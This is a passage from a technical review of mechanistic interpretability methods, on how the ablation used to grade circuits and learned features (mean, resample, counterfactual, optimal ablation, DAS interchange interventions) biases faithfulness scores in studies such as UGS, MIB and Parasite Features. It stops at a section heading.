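Under both zero and mean ablation, removing a task's component circuit damages other tasks about as much as the task itself, while neuron circuits are much more specific. The accuracy drops under the two ablations correlate at 0.97 for component circuits with either search method, and at 0.86 (EAP-IG) and 0.80 (RelP) for neuron circuits. Individual scores do change. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the specificity of EAP-IG's neuron circuits rises from 19.9 to 32.2 points, and the necessity of RelP's neuron circuits falls from 0.48 to 0.39.

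Neither zero nor mean ablation matches the search, which used activations from individual corrupted inputs. Mean ablation is closer because it averages over such inputs, so a strong effect of matching might have made the circuits look consistently more necessary under it than under zero ablation. Necessity rose slightly for components but stayed the same or fell for neurons. The appendix shows that Li and Subramani's conclusions hold under two mismatched ablations, but they did not test resampling, the matching one, which they mention as another option.

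The stability may be partly due to the type of test. Ablating a small circuit leaves most of the model's activations unchanged, so later components receive only a few unusual inputs. A faithfulness test for a small circuit replaces nearly all the activations. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further so that a behavior depends on fewer edges, reports results that fit this explanation. Its circuits use activations from corrupted prompts throughout. When mean activations are used instead, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B score 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scores 0.92. In models without the extra training, the circuits that still score well after a change of ablation generally keep most of the graph's edges. *Circuit Condensation* concludes that the pattern is consistent with scores becoming more sensitive to the choice of ablation as a test ablates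 more edges.

If so, the choice of grading ablation matters most for the small circuits that researchers find most useful. But circuit size alone does not determine how much the choice matters. The Llama-3.2-3B circuit that scores 0.00 and the Llama-3.2-1B circuit that scores 0.92 have the same size setting, although the larger model has more edges left to ablate.

### Choosing a grader to suit the search

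Some researchers deliberately match the two ablations. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how to adapt language models to languages with little training data, finds sets of attention heads with CD-T, a method that breaks activations down relative to a mean or reference activation. The paper grades its circuits with mean ablation and uses zero ablation only as a robustness check, partly because zero ablation is harsher and partly because it fits CD-T less well.

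The check gave a mixed result. Faithfulness varied more under zero ablation. In Llama-3B, a comparison set of heads labelled "near-zero" had the highest faithfulness on several languages when only those heads stayed active, but ablating them did much less damage than ablating the circuit. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* suggests that high faithfulness under zero ablation can reflect redundancy, or the removal of other heads that interfere with the task. This explanation may well be right, and the damage test supports it. Researchers who set aside a low grade because the ablation used to grade a circuit does not suit the one used to find it need similar independent evidence.

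In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed reasons for a choice of ablation. They trained small transformers on Python code with nearly all weights set to zero, so that each neuron has few connections. For each of 20 tasks, they then trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed loss when every node outside it is held at its mean over the training data. They used the same ablation to find each circuit and to grade it by its size.

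One of the two alternatives they considered was activation patching between paired prompts. In early experiments, good scores were much easier to get this way, but the circuits were unsatisfying. For example, in one task the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string, so that it can continue with ".add" or "+=". Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them preserves the name, and the search leaves out the part of the model that copies it. Replacing activations with their means over the training data erases the name, so the circuit has to include that part.

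The other alternative was causal scrubbing, a stricter test that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced in 2022. It requires that values an explanation treats as equivalent be interchangeable, and that performance hold when any node outside the circuit is set to any value it takes on the training data. Mean ablation is a weaker version of the second requirement because it tests only one value per node. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found the full second requirement much harder to meet, even without the first. They acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing.

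They argue that mean ablation is nevertheless unlikely to inflate a circuit's score, because an unusual activation matters only if the circuit depends on the node that carries it. In that case, it should lower performance much more often than raise it. As a check, they also ablated the circuits themselves and found that the models performed badly.

The argument is reasonable for a circuit chosen without reference to means, but less convincing for one that a search has optimised under mean ablation. Even if fixed means rarely help a circuit, a search that rewards low loss will tend to keep the circuits they do help. Gao and colleagues gave the search many chances to find such circuits, because they tuned its settings over 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. They also rescaled and shifted the final logits after pruning, which can hide some of the distortion that means introduce,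 and they say it is unclear whether this step is principled in general. Ablating the circuit's nodes shows that the model needs them, but it doesn't show that replacing the other nodes with their means is harmless.

A direct test would keep each circuit fixed, replace the means with values drawn at random from the training data, and measure how much the loss rises. Gao and colleagues have released the weights and the pruned circuits, so other researchers can run this test.

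## Replacement values learned during the search

In the searches described so far, researchers usually fixed the replacement values in advance. Li and Janson learn them instead. Optimal ablation replaces each ablated component with the constant that does the least damage, and their search method, UGS, can train these constants while it chooses edges. The circuit and the replacement values can then adapt to each other, which is a closer kind of matching than using the same averages for both the search and the grading.

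### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson begin with a question about a single component: how well could the model have done the task without it? Let M(x) be the model's output on prompt x, and M(x, a) its output when the component's activation is a constant a instead. The average loss with that constant is

g(a) = average over prompts x of L(M(x, a), M(x)),

where L is the KL divergence between the two outputs. The optimal constant a* is the value of a that makes g(a) smallest.

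No formula gives the best constant, a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean activation and improve it by gradient descent. If everything after the component were linear and the loss were a squared distance, the mean would be a*. Optimal ablation extends the idea behind mean ablation to networks whose later layers are not linear.

The argument for using the least damaging constant depends on distinguishing deletion, which removes what a component contributes, from spoofing, which gives later components false information. Spoofing can make the model treat the prompt as a different one. It can also conflict with true information from other components and produce activations unlike any seen in training. A researcher who wants to know how much a component matters is interested only in the effect of deletion.

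Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a model that has two possible prompts, x and x′, and relies on one component to tell them apart. The model gives the first answer a probability of 1 on x and the second answer a probability of 1 on x′. If the component's information is removed and the model responds sensibly, it gives each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead carries its activation from x′ while the prompt is x, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. The model has lost the same information in both cases, so the difference in loss is due entirely to spoofing.

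A constant replacement value can avoid spoofing only if it leaves the model's prediction uncertain. Li and Janson acknowledge that such a value may not exist for a component that normally carries exact information about the prompt.

### A gentler grader for every circuit

No replacement independent of the prompt gives a lower loss than a*, even if the replacement A is drawn at random. Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which A always takes the same value.

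1. Sort the runs by the value a that A happened to take. Because A does not depend on the prompt, each group contains the usual mix of prompts, and its average loss is g(a).
2. The overall loss is therefore the average of g(A) over the possible values of A.
3. No g(a) is lower than g(a*), so their average cannot be lower either.

For example, if A takes three equally likely values with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, random replacement gives an average loss of 0.6, while using the first value every time gives 0.2. The first step fails for counterfactual ablation because its replacement comes from a prompt paired with the original. The proof does not establish which of those two ablations gives the lower loss.

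The same argument works for a whole circuit if a stands for the full list of constants used outside it. Optimal ablation then gives every circuit, good or bad, a better score than zero, mean or resample ablation would. This improvement differs from a matched advantage because it applies to every score in the column, and it would remain even if every search returned the same circuit.

Random circuits show this clearly because no search has fitted them to any ablation. Li and Janson compared random IOI circuits of 400 to 500 edges with circuits that UGS found. To save time, they trained the optimal constants for only 200 batches in this comparison.

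| Ablation | Loss of random circuits | Loss of UGS circuit found with the same ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | 6.527 | 1.779 |
| Mean | 4.529 | 0.264 |
| Counterfactual | 4.264 | 0.191 |
| Optimal | 2.723 | 0.176 |

For the random circuits, loss under optimal ablation is 58% lower than under resampling, 40% lower than under mean ablation and 36% lower than under counterfactual ablation, and matching does not contribute to these differences.

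The proof does not strictly guarantee these results. When grading circuits, Li and Janson use the same constant for a component at every token position, while their means vary by position. Training therefore cannot reach the position-specific means, and it may not find the best constant either. The proof also applies only to the loss that the constants minimise. Faithfulness based on logits can behave differently, which is how the hand-found IOI circuit could score further from 1 under optimal ablation than under mean ablation when Zhang and colleagues graded it.

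### Learning the edges and the constants together

UGS trains the constants and the choice of edges in the same runs, so the constants can change along with the circuit. It keeps a probability θ that each edge belongs to the circuit. At each training step, it draws a weight α that mixes the edge's original activation with the constant, as in Edge Pruning. A weight of 1 keeps the edge intact, and 0 ablates it fully. With probability θ(1 − θ), UGS draws α uniformly between 0 and 1. Otherwise it sets α to 0 or 1, with probabilities that make the average weight equal to θ. If θ is 0.5, the weight is 1 in 37.5% of draws, 0 in another 37.5%, and in between in the remaining 25%. If θ is 0.9, the in-between share falls to 9%, so UGS draws partial weights most often for edges whose place in the circuit is still uncertain.

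For each edge with a weight α between 0 and 1, UGS computes the slope of the loss with respect to α. The average of this slope from 0 to 1 equals the change in loss between ablating the edge and keeping it. One batch therefore gives estimates for many edges, although edges with in-between weights in the same run can interfere with each other's estimates. UGS raises θ if keeping the edge lowers the loss by more than a penalty for circuit size, and reduces θ otherwise. By the end of training, nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and the edges with probabilities above 0.5 form the circuit.

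The constants train at a lower learning rate, and an edge contributes to the update only when its weight is exactly 0. If an edge with a weight of 0.5 contributed, training would favor a constant that works well when mixed with the original activation, which can be a poor replacement for a component that has lost all its information. All the ablated edges from a component share one constant. Separate constants for each edge would not reveal anything about the prompt either, but Li and Janson suspect that they might add to the model's computational capacity.

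Li and Janson discard the constants learned during the search before grading. For every circuit, regardless of search method, they start again from the means and train new constants for 10,000 batches. A UGS circuit therefore gains no advantage from its old constants. Its search and grading ablations still match, because UGS selected its edges to work well with trained constants.

### Results at equal circuit size

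On the IOI task, the 1,000-edge UGS circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the corresponding circuit under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. Li and Janson conclude that small circuits explain much more of the model's performance than earlier measures had indicated.

UGS searched for each circuit with the same ablation later used to grade it, so none of the four losses comes from a mismatched pair. The gaps between the losses reflect both how much the grading ablation disrupts the model and how the circuits differ, so they cannot show how much matching contributed. The random circuits suggest that a less disruptive grading ablation could explain the gap between mean and optimal ablation. At 400 to 500 edges, switching from mean to optimal ablation lowered the loss by 33% for the UGS circuits and by 40%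 for random ones. This comparison is rough because the random circuits' losses are more than ten times as high.

The gap with resampling depends heavily on the prompts. Li and Janson resampled from the whole IOI set, which contains several sentence templates. A prompt about Alice and Bob finding a bone could receive activations from one about Charlie and David having an argument, with different words at nearly every position. Their greater-than prompts all follow one template, and the UGS circuit under resampling had a loss of only 0.056 on them, compared with 1.779 on IOI. The 88% figure is therefore weak evidence about resampling between prompts with the same template, which many circuit studies do.

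The 32% gap with counterfactual ablation is the most interesting of the three because it does not follow from the proof. In a conference presentation, Li and Janson note that counterfactual ablation removes less information than optimal ablation but still gives a higher loss. They take this as evidence that spoofing causes most of the loss.

The two losses come from different circuits, but the selection argument allows a comparison if the counterfactual search found nearly the best circuit under counterfactual ablation. The circuit found with optimal ablation can then do little better under counterfactual ablation, so its loss must rise by at least about 47% when counterfactual activations replace the constants. The switch removes no further information, so the rise must come from misleading values. This is good evidence for spoofing, but the rise makes up about a third of the loss under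 counterfactual ablation. To show that spoofing causes most of that loss, Li and Janson would need to estimate the effect of deletion separately.

### An uneven comparison between search methods

UGS gave lower losses than ACDC and EAP at every circuit size and under every ablation Li and Janson tried. When they graded with counterfactual ablation, all the searches had used it too, so the comparison was fair in that respect. UGS found a 385-edge IOI circuit with a loss of 0.220. ACDC needed about twice as many edges to reach a similar loss, and its best circuit of similar size had about twice the loss.

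The comparison under optimal ablation is less even. ACDC and EAP cannot search with optimal constants, so Li and Janson evaluated circuits that these methods had found with counterfactual ablation. UGS and HCGS, a similar mask method adapted from work on pruning, searched with optimal ablation, so their search matched the evaluation. UGS's lead over ACDC and EAP in this test could therefore come from a better algorithm, from matching, or from both. Matching does not explain its lead over HCGS, since both methods were matched.

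A fairer test would hold the algorithm fixed. Li and Janson already have UGS circuits found with mean, resample, counterfactual and optimal ablation. Grading all of them with optimal ablation would show how much matching the two ablations helps at each circuit size. This would require training a set of constants for each circuit, but no new searches. The MIB benchmark used optimal constants for discovery but counterfactuals for grading, so its results cannot show the effect of matching.

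### What the manual circuits show

Li and Janson also graded the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand for IOI and greater-than. The table shows how much lower an optimised circuit's loss was than the manual circuit's. The optimised circuit had as many edges as the manual one under optimal ablation and fewer under the other ablations.

| Task | Mean, resample and counterfactual ablation | Optimal ablation |
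|---|---|---|
| IOI | 84–85% lower | 29% lower |
| Greater-than | 70–84% lower | 42% lower |

On IOI, the manual circuit had more than six times the loss of an optimised circuit under the older ablations, but only 1.4 times under optimal ablation. Li and Janson argue that the manual circuits probably contain the important components, because researchers chose them after carefully studying the mechanism. If so, the large gaps under the older ablations are misleading, and spoofing is the likely cause. Miller and colleagues suspected something similar when the IOI circuit scored worse with means taken over few prompts. They suggest that these noisy means push the model towards particular wrong answers as well as destroying information.

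A different explanation is that the optimised circuits had adapted to the replacement values used to grade them under the older ablations, but the manual circuit had no chance to. For optimal ablation, Li and Janson train the constants separately for each circuit, so the manual circuit also benefits from fitting. This would narrow the gap even if the manual circuit lacked something important.

Both explanations require the older ablations to insert misleading values, but they cast doubt on different scores. Li and Janson's reading implies that the manual circuit's loss was too high under the older ablations. If the optimised circuits instead adapted to the grader, their low losses overstate how much of the mechanism they contain.

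If UGS came close to finding the best circuit under optimal ablation, the published figures imply that no circuit of the manual circuit's size or smaller could beat the manual one by much more than 29% under that ablation. This limit would also apply to the circuits found with the older ablations, which beat the manual circuit by 84% or 85% when graded with those ablations, so they would lose most of their lead. That lead must then have come mainly from tolerating the inserted values, unless the trained constants also compensate for components missing from the manual circuit.

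Grading the mean-ablation circuits with counterfactuals, and the counterfactual circuits with means, would help explain the lead over the manual circuit. If a circuit found with means still had a much lower loss than the manual circuit under counterfactuals, its advantage would not be specific to means. If the lead shrank sharply, the better explanation would be that the search had fitted the circuit to the ablation used to grade it. Both ablations insert fixed or borrowed activations, so neither test would tune replacement values to the manual circuit.

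### Whether trained constants can repair a circuit

Li and Janson considered whether constants could make up for missing components. With enough freedom, training the constants might act like fine-tuning and make unrelated parts of the model perform the task. They argue that this is unlikely because a constant adds no new computation. In support of this, random circuits with trained constants still had a loss of 2.723, about 15 times that of the UGS circuit. In a smaller test, further training did not lower the random circuits' loss much.

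Random circuits are an easy test, however, because they lack most of the mechanism. A manual circuit may lack only a few parts that a well-chosen constant could replace. A harder test would be to remove the S-inhibition heads from the manual IOI circuit, train new constants, and check whether performance recovers. If it did, a low loss under optimal ablation would not show that a circuit contains everything the model uses.

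Li and Janson also acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They doubt that a model would contain many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because such redundancy would waste capacity. The IOI task gives some reason for caution, since Wang and colleagues found backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the main name movers are ablated. Trained constants might make it easier for such heads to take over.

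Other evidence suggests that the manual IOI circuit has problems besides spoofing. When Zhang and colleagues used trained constants, some docstring circuits agreed better with the model on both its correct answers and its errors, but large gaps in agreement remained for IOI. Adding heads at particular positions had helped the manual circuit reproduce the model's errors, so it was probably missing relevant components. Because GPT-2 small makes so few errors on the task, a circuit can miss these components and still have a low average loss.

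### The prompts used to train the constants

Because the constants are fitted, they depend on the choice of training prompts, unlike zeros. Fitting one constant for each head, each MLP layer and the input embedding in GPT-2 small means training about 19,000 numbers. If Li and Janson had trained and graded on the same small set of prompts, some of the low loss could have come from memorising that set.

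Li and Janson describe a split between training and test data for their work on factual recall, but not for the circuits. They provide their code, so readers can check for such details. Memorisation is probably a minor problem here, because IOI prompts come from templates and new ones are easy to generate. The pseudocode for UGS samples new inputs at every step. Zhang and colleagues excluded duplicates between the prompts that produced their replacement activations and those used for discovery and evaluation.

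Training the constants on some templates and grading on others would show whether they represent missing information in general or only suit the templates they were trained on. Grading on new prompts from the same templates would not show this, because the constants are already fitted to those templates.

### Learned constants in causal tracing

Li and Janson's work on factual recall does include a held-out test. They used causal tracing, the corrupt-and-restore procedure Zhang and Nanda also used, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They corrupted the subject's name in GPT-2 XL with either Gaussian noise or a trained constant. They trained the constant on 60% of the prompts and tested both methods on the other 40%.

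On the test prompts, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Noise lowered this to 12.3%, and the constant to 8.7%. Li and Janson then restored five adjacent attention layers at a time, at the last token of the prompt. With the constant, the largest recovery was 42.6% of the lost probability, from restoring layers 30 to 34. With noise, the largest recovery was 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant thus showed much more clearly where the relevant computation happens.

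The higher peak may be partly due to fitting. Li and Janson trained the constant to minimize the probability still missing after they restored the layers under test, and this missing probability determines the reported effect. Fitting does not easily explain the lower effects in layers 15 to 23, because the training objective favors higher recovery there too. A more likely explanation is that noise leaves part of the subject's name in the embeddings, so restoring almost any layer under noise can help a little.

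## Features trained on the intervention that grades them

Li and Janson trained the values that replace a component's activation, but they always replaced the whole activation. Other researchers replace only part of it and use training to choose which part. The residual stream at one token is a vector that can carry several pieces of information at once. Many researchers think each piece lies along its own directions, which are weighted combinations of the vector's entries. To find the directions for one piece, they swap parts of activations between prompts, and they then grade the result with the same kind of swap.

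### Swapping part of an activation

An interchange intervention here needs a base prompt, a source prompt and a hypothesis about the algorithm the model uses. Suppose the hypothesis for IOI is that the model works out whether the repeated name came first or second, then outputs the other name. In the base prompt about John and Mary, the repeated name, "John", comes first, while in the source prompt the repeated name comes second. The researcher copies the part of the activation thought to encode this position from the source run into the base run. Under the hypothesized algorithm, the model should now treat the second name, "Mary", as the repeated one and answer "John". Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of prompt pairs on which the model's answer after the intervention matches the algorithm's.

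For a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

new activation = base + ((source − base) · v) v.

Everything at right angles to v keeps its base value. This is resample ablation restricted to one direction, but the aim is to insert a particular value, not just remove one.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to show why the choice of directions matters. The network checks whether two inputs are both 1. Its neurons hold h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If h₁ stood for the first input, copying it from the source should make the answer "true", but the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. The swap fails because the neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Undoing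 the rotation, copying the first coordinate from the source and rotating again gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the answer is "true".

### How distributed alignment search works

Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns such a rotation by gradient descent:

1. The researcher chooses an activation to intervene on and the number of dimensions the variable may occupy. DAS starts with a random rotation.
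2. For a base and a source prompt, the researcher computes the answer the algorithm would give if the variable took its source value.
3. DAS runs the network on both prompts, rotates both activations, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates back, and lets the base run finish.
4. The loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the algorithm's answer. DAS adjusts the rotation to lower this loss and leaves the network's weights alone.
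5. After training on many pairs, the researcher measures IIA, preferably on new pairs.

The loss and the grade differ slightly, since cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence rises, even after the answer is right. But both use the same intervention, so DAS is a matched search, and the selection argument applies even when grading uses new prompts.

In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a network to determine whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. On training pairs, DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for the two equality relations, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. They also ran DAS on untrained networks, which perform at chance (50%). DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. Geiger and colleagues took this as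 reassurance that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviors from random structure. It also shows that DAS can raise the score of a network that has learned nothing if the activation is large enough.

### The causal variable track of MIB

The MIB benchmark has a track for locating variables as well as one for circuits. Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with three kinds of ready-made features: neurons, principal components and features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Neurons here are the individual entries of an activation, principal components are the directions along which activations vary most, and SAEs are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. For each kind, they trained a mask that selects which features to swap. A baseline swaps the whole activation.

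The table gives IIA in percent for five of the 18 combinations of variable, task and model that they scored this way. Each entry shows the average over layers, with the best layer's score in parentheses. The last row comes from prompts that ask for a city's country, continent or language, where a good swap changes only one attribute.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons, mask | Principal components, mask | SAE features, mask | Whole activation |
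|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, ARC easy, Gemma-2 | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| Position of answer, ARC easy, Gemma-2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Position of answer, multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Carried one, addition, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |

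DAS has the highest average in 17 of the 18 combinations. The exception is the carried 1 in Gemma-2, where every method is at chance. Mueller and colleagues call DAS's lead "not surprising", because only DAS learns its features with supervision from the algorithm, and they treat DAS as a "skyline" for unsupervised methods.

Mueller and colleagues also trained the masks to maximise the same faithfulness score on the same kind of swap, so every method that selects features is partly matched. But a mask can only choose among existing features, whereas DAS can rotate the features themselves. DAS could have found the subspace spanned by any set of neurons or principal components, so with the same number of dimensions and an exact search, it could not score lower than either mask on the training pairs. Its lead over the neuron masks, which averages 9.6 points across the 18 combinations, combines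 this advantage with any effect of how the model stores the variable. Mueller and colleagues conclude from the lead that directions are generally better units of analysis than neurons. That may well be true, but the lead is weak evidence for it because DAS had more freedom to optimise the score.

The comparison between SAE features and neurons is more reliable. Both went through the same mask training and grading, and the larger dictionary gave the SAE masks more features to choose from. Neurons still have the higher average in all 16 combinations that include both, by about 7 points. Matching probably doesn't explain that gap. The result still depends on the intervention in another way, because it concerns how well features transfer a value between prompts. SAE features could be better for other purposes.

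The first row of the table is surprising because swapping the full activation at the best layer transfers the answer perfectly, while DAS scores 94%. Across the five combinations with this variable, the full swap beats DAS four times and ties once. Late in the network, the activation already contains the answer, so a full swap copies the answer too. Transferring the answer's position without the answer itself requires a selective swap, so DAS can legitimately beat the full swap in that case. It is much odder for a partial swap to beat a full one when nothing needs to be left out.

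### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can change the output as predicted without acting on the variable the model uses. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The third value carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, because it is always 0.

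Swapping along the direction halfway between the first and second values, with a source input x′, changes the hidden values to ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output to 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. The swap works perfectly even though the third value has not changed. The difference between the inputs comes from the disconnected first value, and swapping along this direction adds half of it to the dormant second value.

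To look for this in GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues trained DAS directions for the order of the names in IOI prompts, using pairs of prompts that differ only in that order. One direction was in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, to which Wang and colleagues had assigned no significant role in the circuit. At least three quarters of the dimensions of those activations have no effect on the MLP's output. Another direction was in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the two names each swap removed. At 100% the names are tied on average, and above that the name that normally has the lower logit tends to have the higher one.

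| What they swapped | Logit difference removed | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, attention gradient | 111.5% | 45.1% |

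The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, while the residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the first is an illusion and the second is faithful. They ask for evidence beyond the effect of the swap, but they don't reject DAS.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object to the label. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so even a correct direction can have a disconnected part. When they apply the test to the toy network's third hidden value, which everyone agrees is the right one, it keeps only 20% of its effect.

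This counterexample depends on a detail of the calculation. Wu and colleagues leave the direction shortened after removing its disconnected part, whereas Makelov and colleagues restore it to length 1. They remark that restoring the length would make the apparent illusion larger, but it would do the opposite. The remaining direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and a swap along it gives an output of x′, the full effect. But the illusory direction also passes, since removing its disconnected part leaves the same (0, 2, 1)/√5. The toy network's output depends on only one direction, so the network cannot show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

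Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's answer on only about 4% of pairs, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They also point out, correctly, that a large percentage of a tiny logit difference means little, but the difference here starts at about 3.5 on average, and removing 46.7% of it lowers the odds from roughly 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues anticipate the objection, arguing that several components share this job, so one that moves the odds this far matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues have the stronger argument on factual recall, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it could succeed by always producing the source answer.

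The two groups mostly agree on what the swaps do. The first row of the table seems hardest to defend in the MLP case. Swapping everything in the MLP transfers none of the name order, so the transfer along one direction can't be something the MLP normally passes on by itself.

### When a part exceeds the whole

The residual-stream direction also has a higher IIA than the whole activation, 74.8% against 54.8%. The direction in the last row of the table, which Makelov and colleagues computed from the name mover heads' attention without training on swaps, reaches 45.1%. The trained direction might be a cleaner version of the variable, or training might have added to its effect.

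Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give reasons to suspect the training. They prove that when an activation is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of swapping each part sum, to first order, to the effect of swapping the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction. Suppose the two prompts' activations differ by (1, 0) and the output responds equally to both coordinates. Swapping everything has an effect of 1. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) and scores 1.207, because swapping along it also moves the second coordinate, which changing the prompt never does. If the output responds only to the second coordinate, swapping everything has no effect, but the best direction still has an effect of 0.5, which is the illusion that Makelov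 and colleagues described.

Cross-entropy rewards a larger effect, so it favours such directions. On a sentiment task in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, DAS moved the log odds three times as far as changing the prompt did. This was measured just before the output, where swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz then kept the intervention but trained with a squared error whose target was the effect of changing the prompt. This brought DAS close to that effect across fourteen models. Training on the grading intervention therefore inflates the effect mainly when the objective rewards a larger one. However, matching the target doesn't show that a direction is the right one, because the direction was trained to match it.

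Inside the networks, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than the whole swap at most of the places tested, including some where the whole swap had no significant effect. This could matter for MIB, which averages over layers, so a method scores higher if it succeeds in many places. MIB is less exposed than benchmarks that score log odds, because IIA doesn't rise any further once the answer is right, and on many of MIB's pairs a swap that changes too much lowers the score.

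### What unrestricted maps can fit

DAS uses rotations, so it assumes that variables lie along straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map from activations to variables can be any invertible function. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
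- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in their proper order.
- The network solves the task, so its ordinary answers agree with the algorithm's.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the task, there are invertible maps, one per layer, that make every interchange intervention on the network agree with the algorithm, provided the swapped values come from real inputs or from other such interventions. IIA is then 100% whatever the network does internally. Roughly, the second assumption lets the map distinguish the inputs, and the third guarantees that some activation can be substituted to produce the required answer.

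The theorem proves that such maps exist, but not that anyone can learn them from a limited number of prompts or that they will work on new ones. It does not cover rotations, so it does not make MIB's scores meaningless. The experiments go beyond the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. Using flexible neural networks as maps, Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% on held-out IOI prompts in language models with random weights, but IIA was low when the test prompts used names that had not appeared in training. A held-out set can therefore be too similar to the training set to expose this kind of fitting, and MIB's private IOI test set sensibly uses new names and objects.

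### Grading with a different intervention

A harder test is to train a subspace with swaps and then ablate it. If the model uses the subspace to compute the variable, removing it should hurt performance on the task. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, ran this test on the carried one in two-digit addition, using Llama-3.1-8B. Rotations had located this variable poorly in MIB. They made the method slightly more flexible by adding an invertible linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, and obtained a subspace that controlled the tens digit well. With the subspace removed, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% normally and 99.12% on average after removing random subspaces of the same size.

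So a feature can do very well on the intervention it was trained for and hardly matter under another. *Parasite Features* acknowledges that later components might compensate for the loss, which would hide a real role. But two other tests support the same conclusion. When the researchers moved activations around the learned plane, one direction separated prompts with a carry from those without, while a perpendicular direction changed the answer. For ordinary subject–verb agreement, by contrast, the prompts already lay in the regions that produce their own answers. The same procedure could also make the carry add or subtract amounts other than 10, which no correct method of addition would do.

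Training towards a wrong algorithm is a generally useful control, because a high score for a plausible variable is more convincing if the same training fails on an implausible one. In Pythia-1B, though, *Parasite Features* found a map under which the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural, even though English has no such rule and the model has no reason to have learned one.

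*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a fuller ablation test for a DAS direction in one attention head of Pythia-1B. The test mean-ablates the head's whole output, the direction alone, or everything except the direction. If the direction carries the information that the verb depends on, ablating it alone should do about as much damage as ablating the whole output, and ablating everything else should do little.

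Features can also be graded by steering, which adds a feature's direction to activations to change what a model writes. Mueller and colleagues note that SAE features also do poorly against simple baselines on AxBench, a steering benchmark. This gives that part of their finding some support from an intervention that wasn't used to train the masks. MIB has no comparable check on DAS's lead over neuron masks. Mean ablation of the subspaces and masks already trained for MIB would provide one, if the researchers compared features of equal dimension and measured damage to the chosen variable separately from damage to everything else.

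## Whether the grading ablation picks the better of two circuits

A grading ablation can lead a researcher to choose the wrong circuit from several candidates only if it changes the order of their scores. Adding 0.1 to the faithfulness of every circuit, for example, would distort the scores but not change the choice. Geng and colleagues therefore took pairs of equally large circuits and checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness also reproduced the model's answers better.

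### How the experiments define misranking

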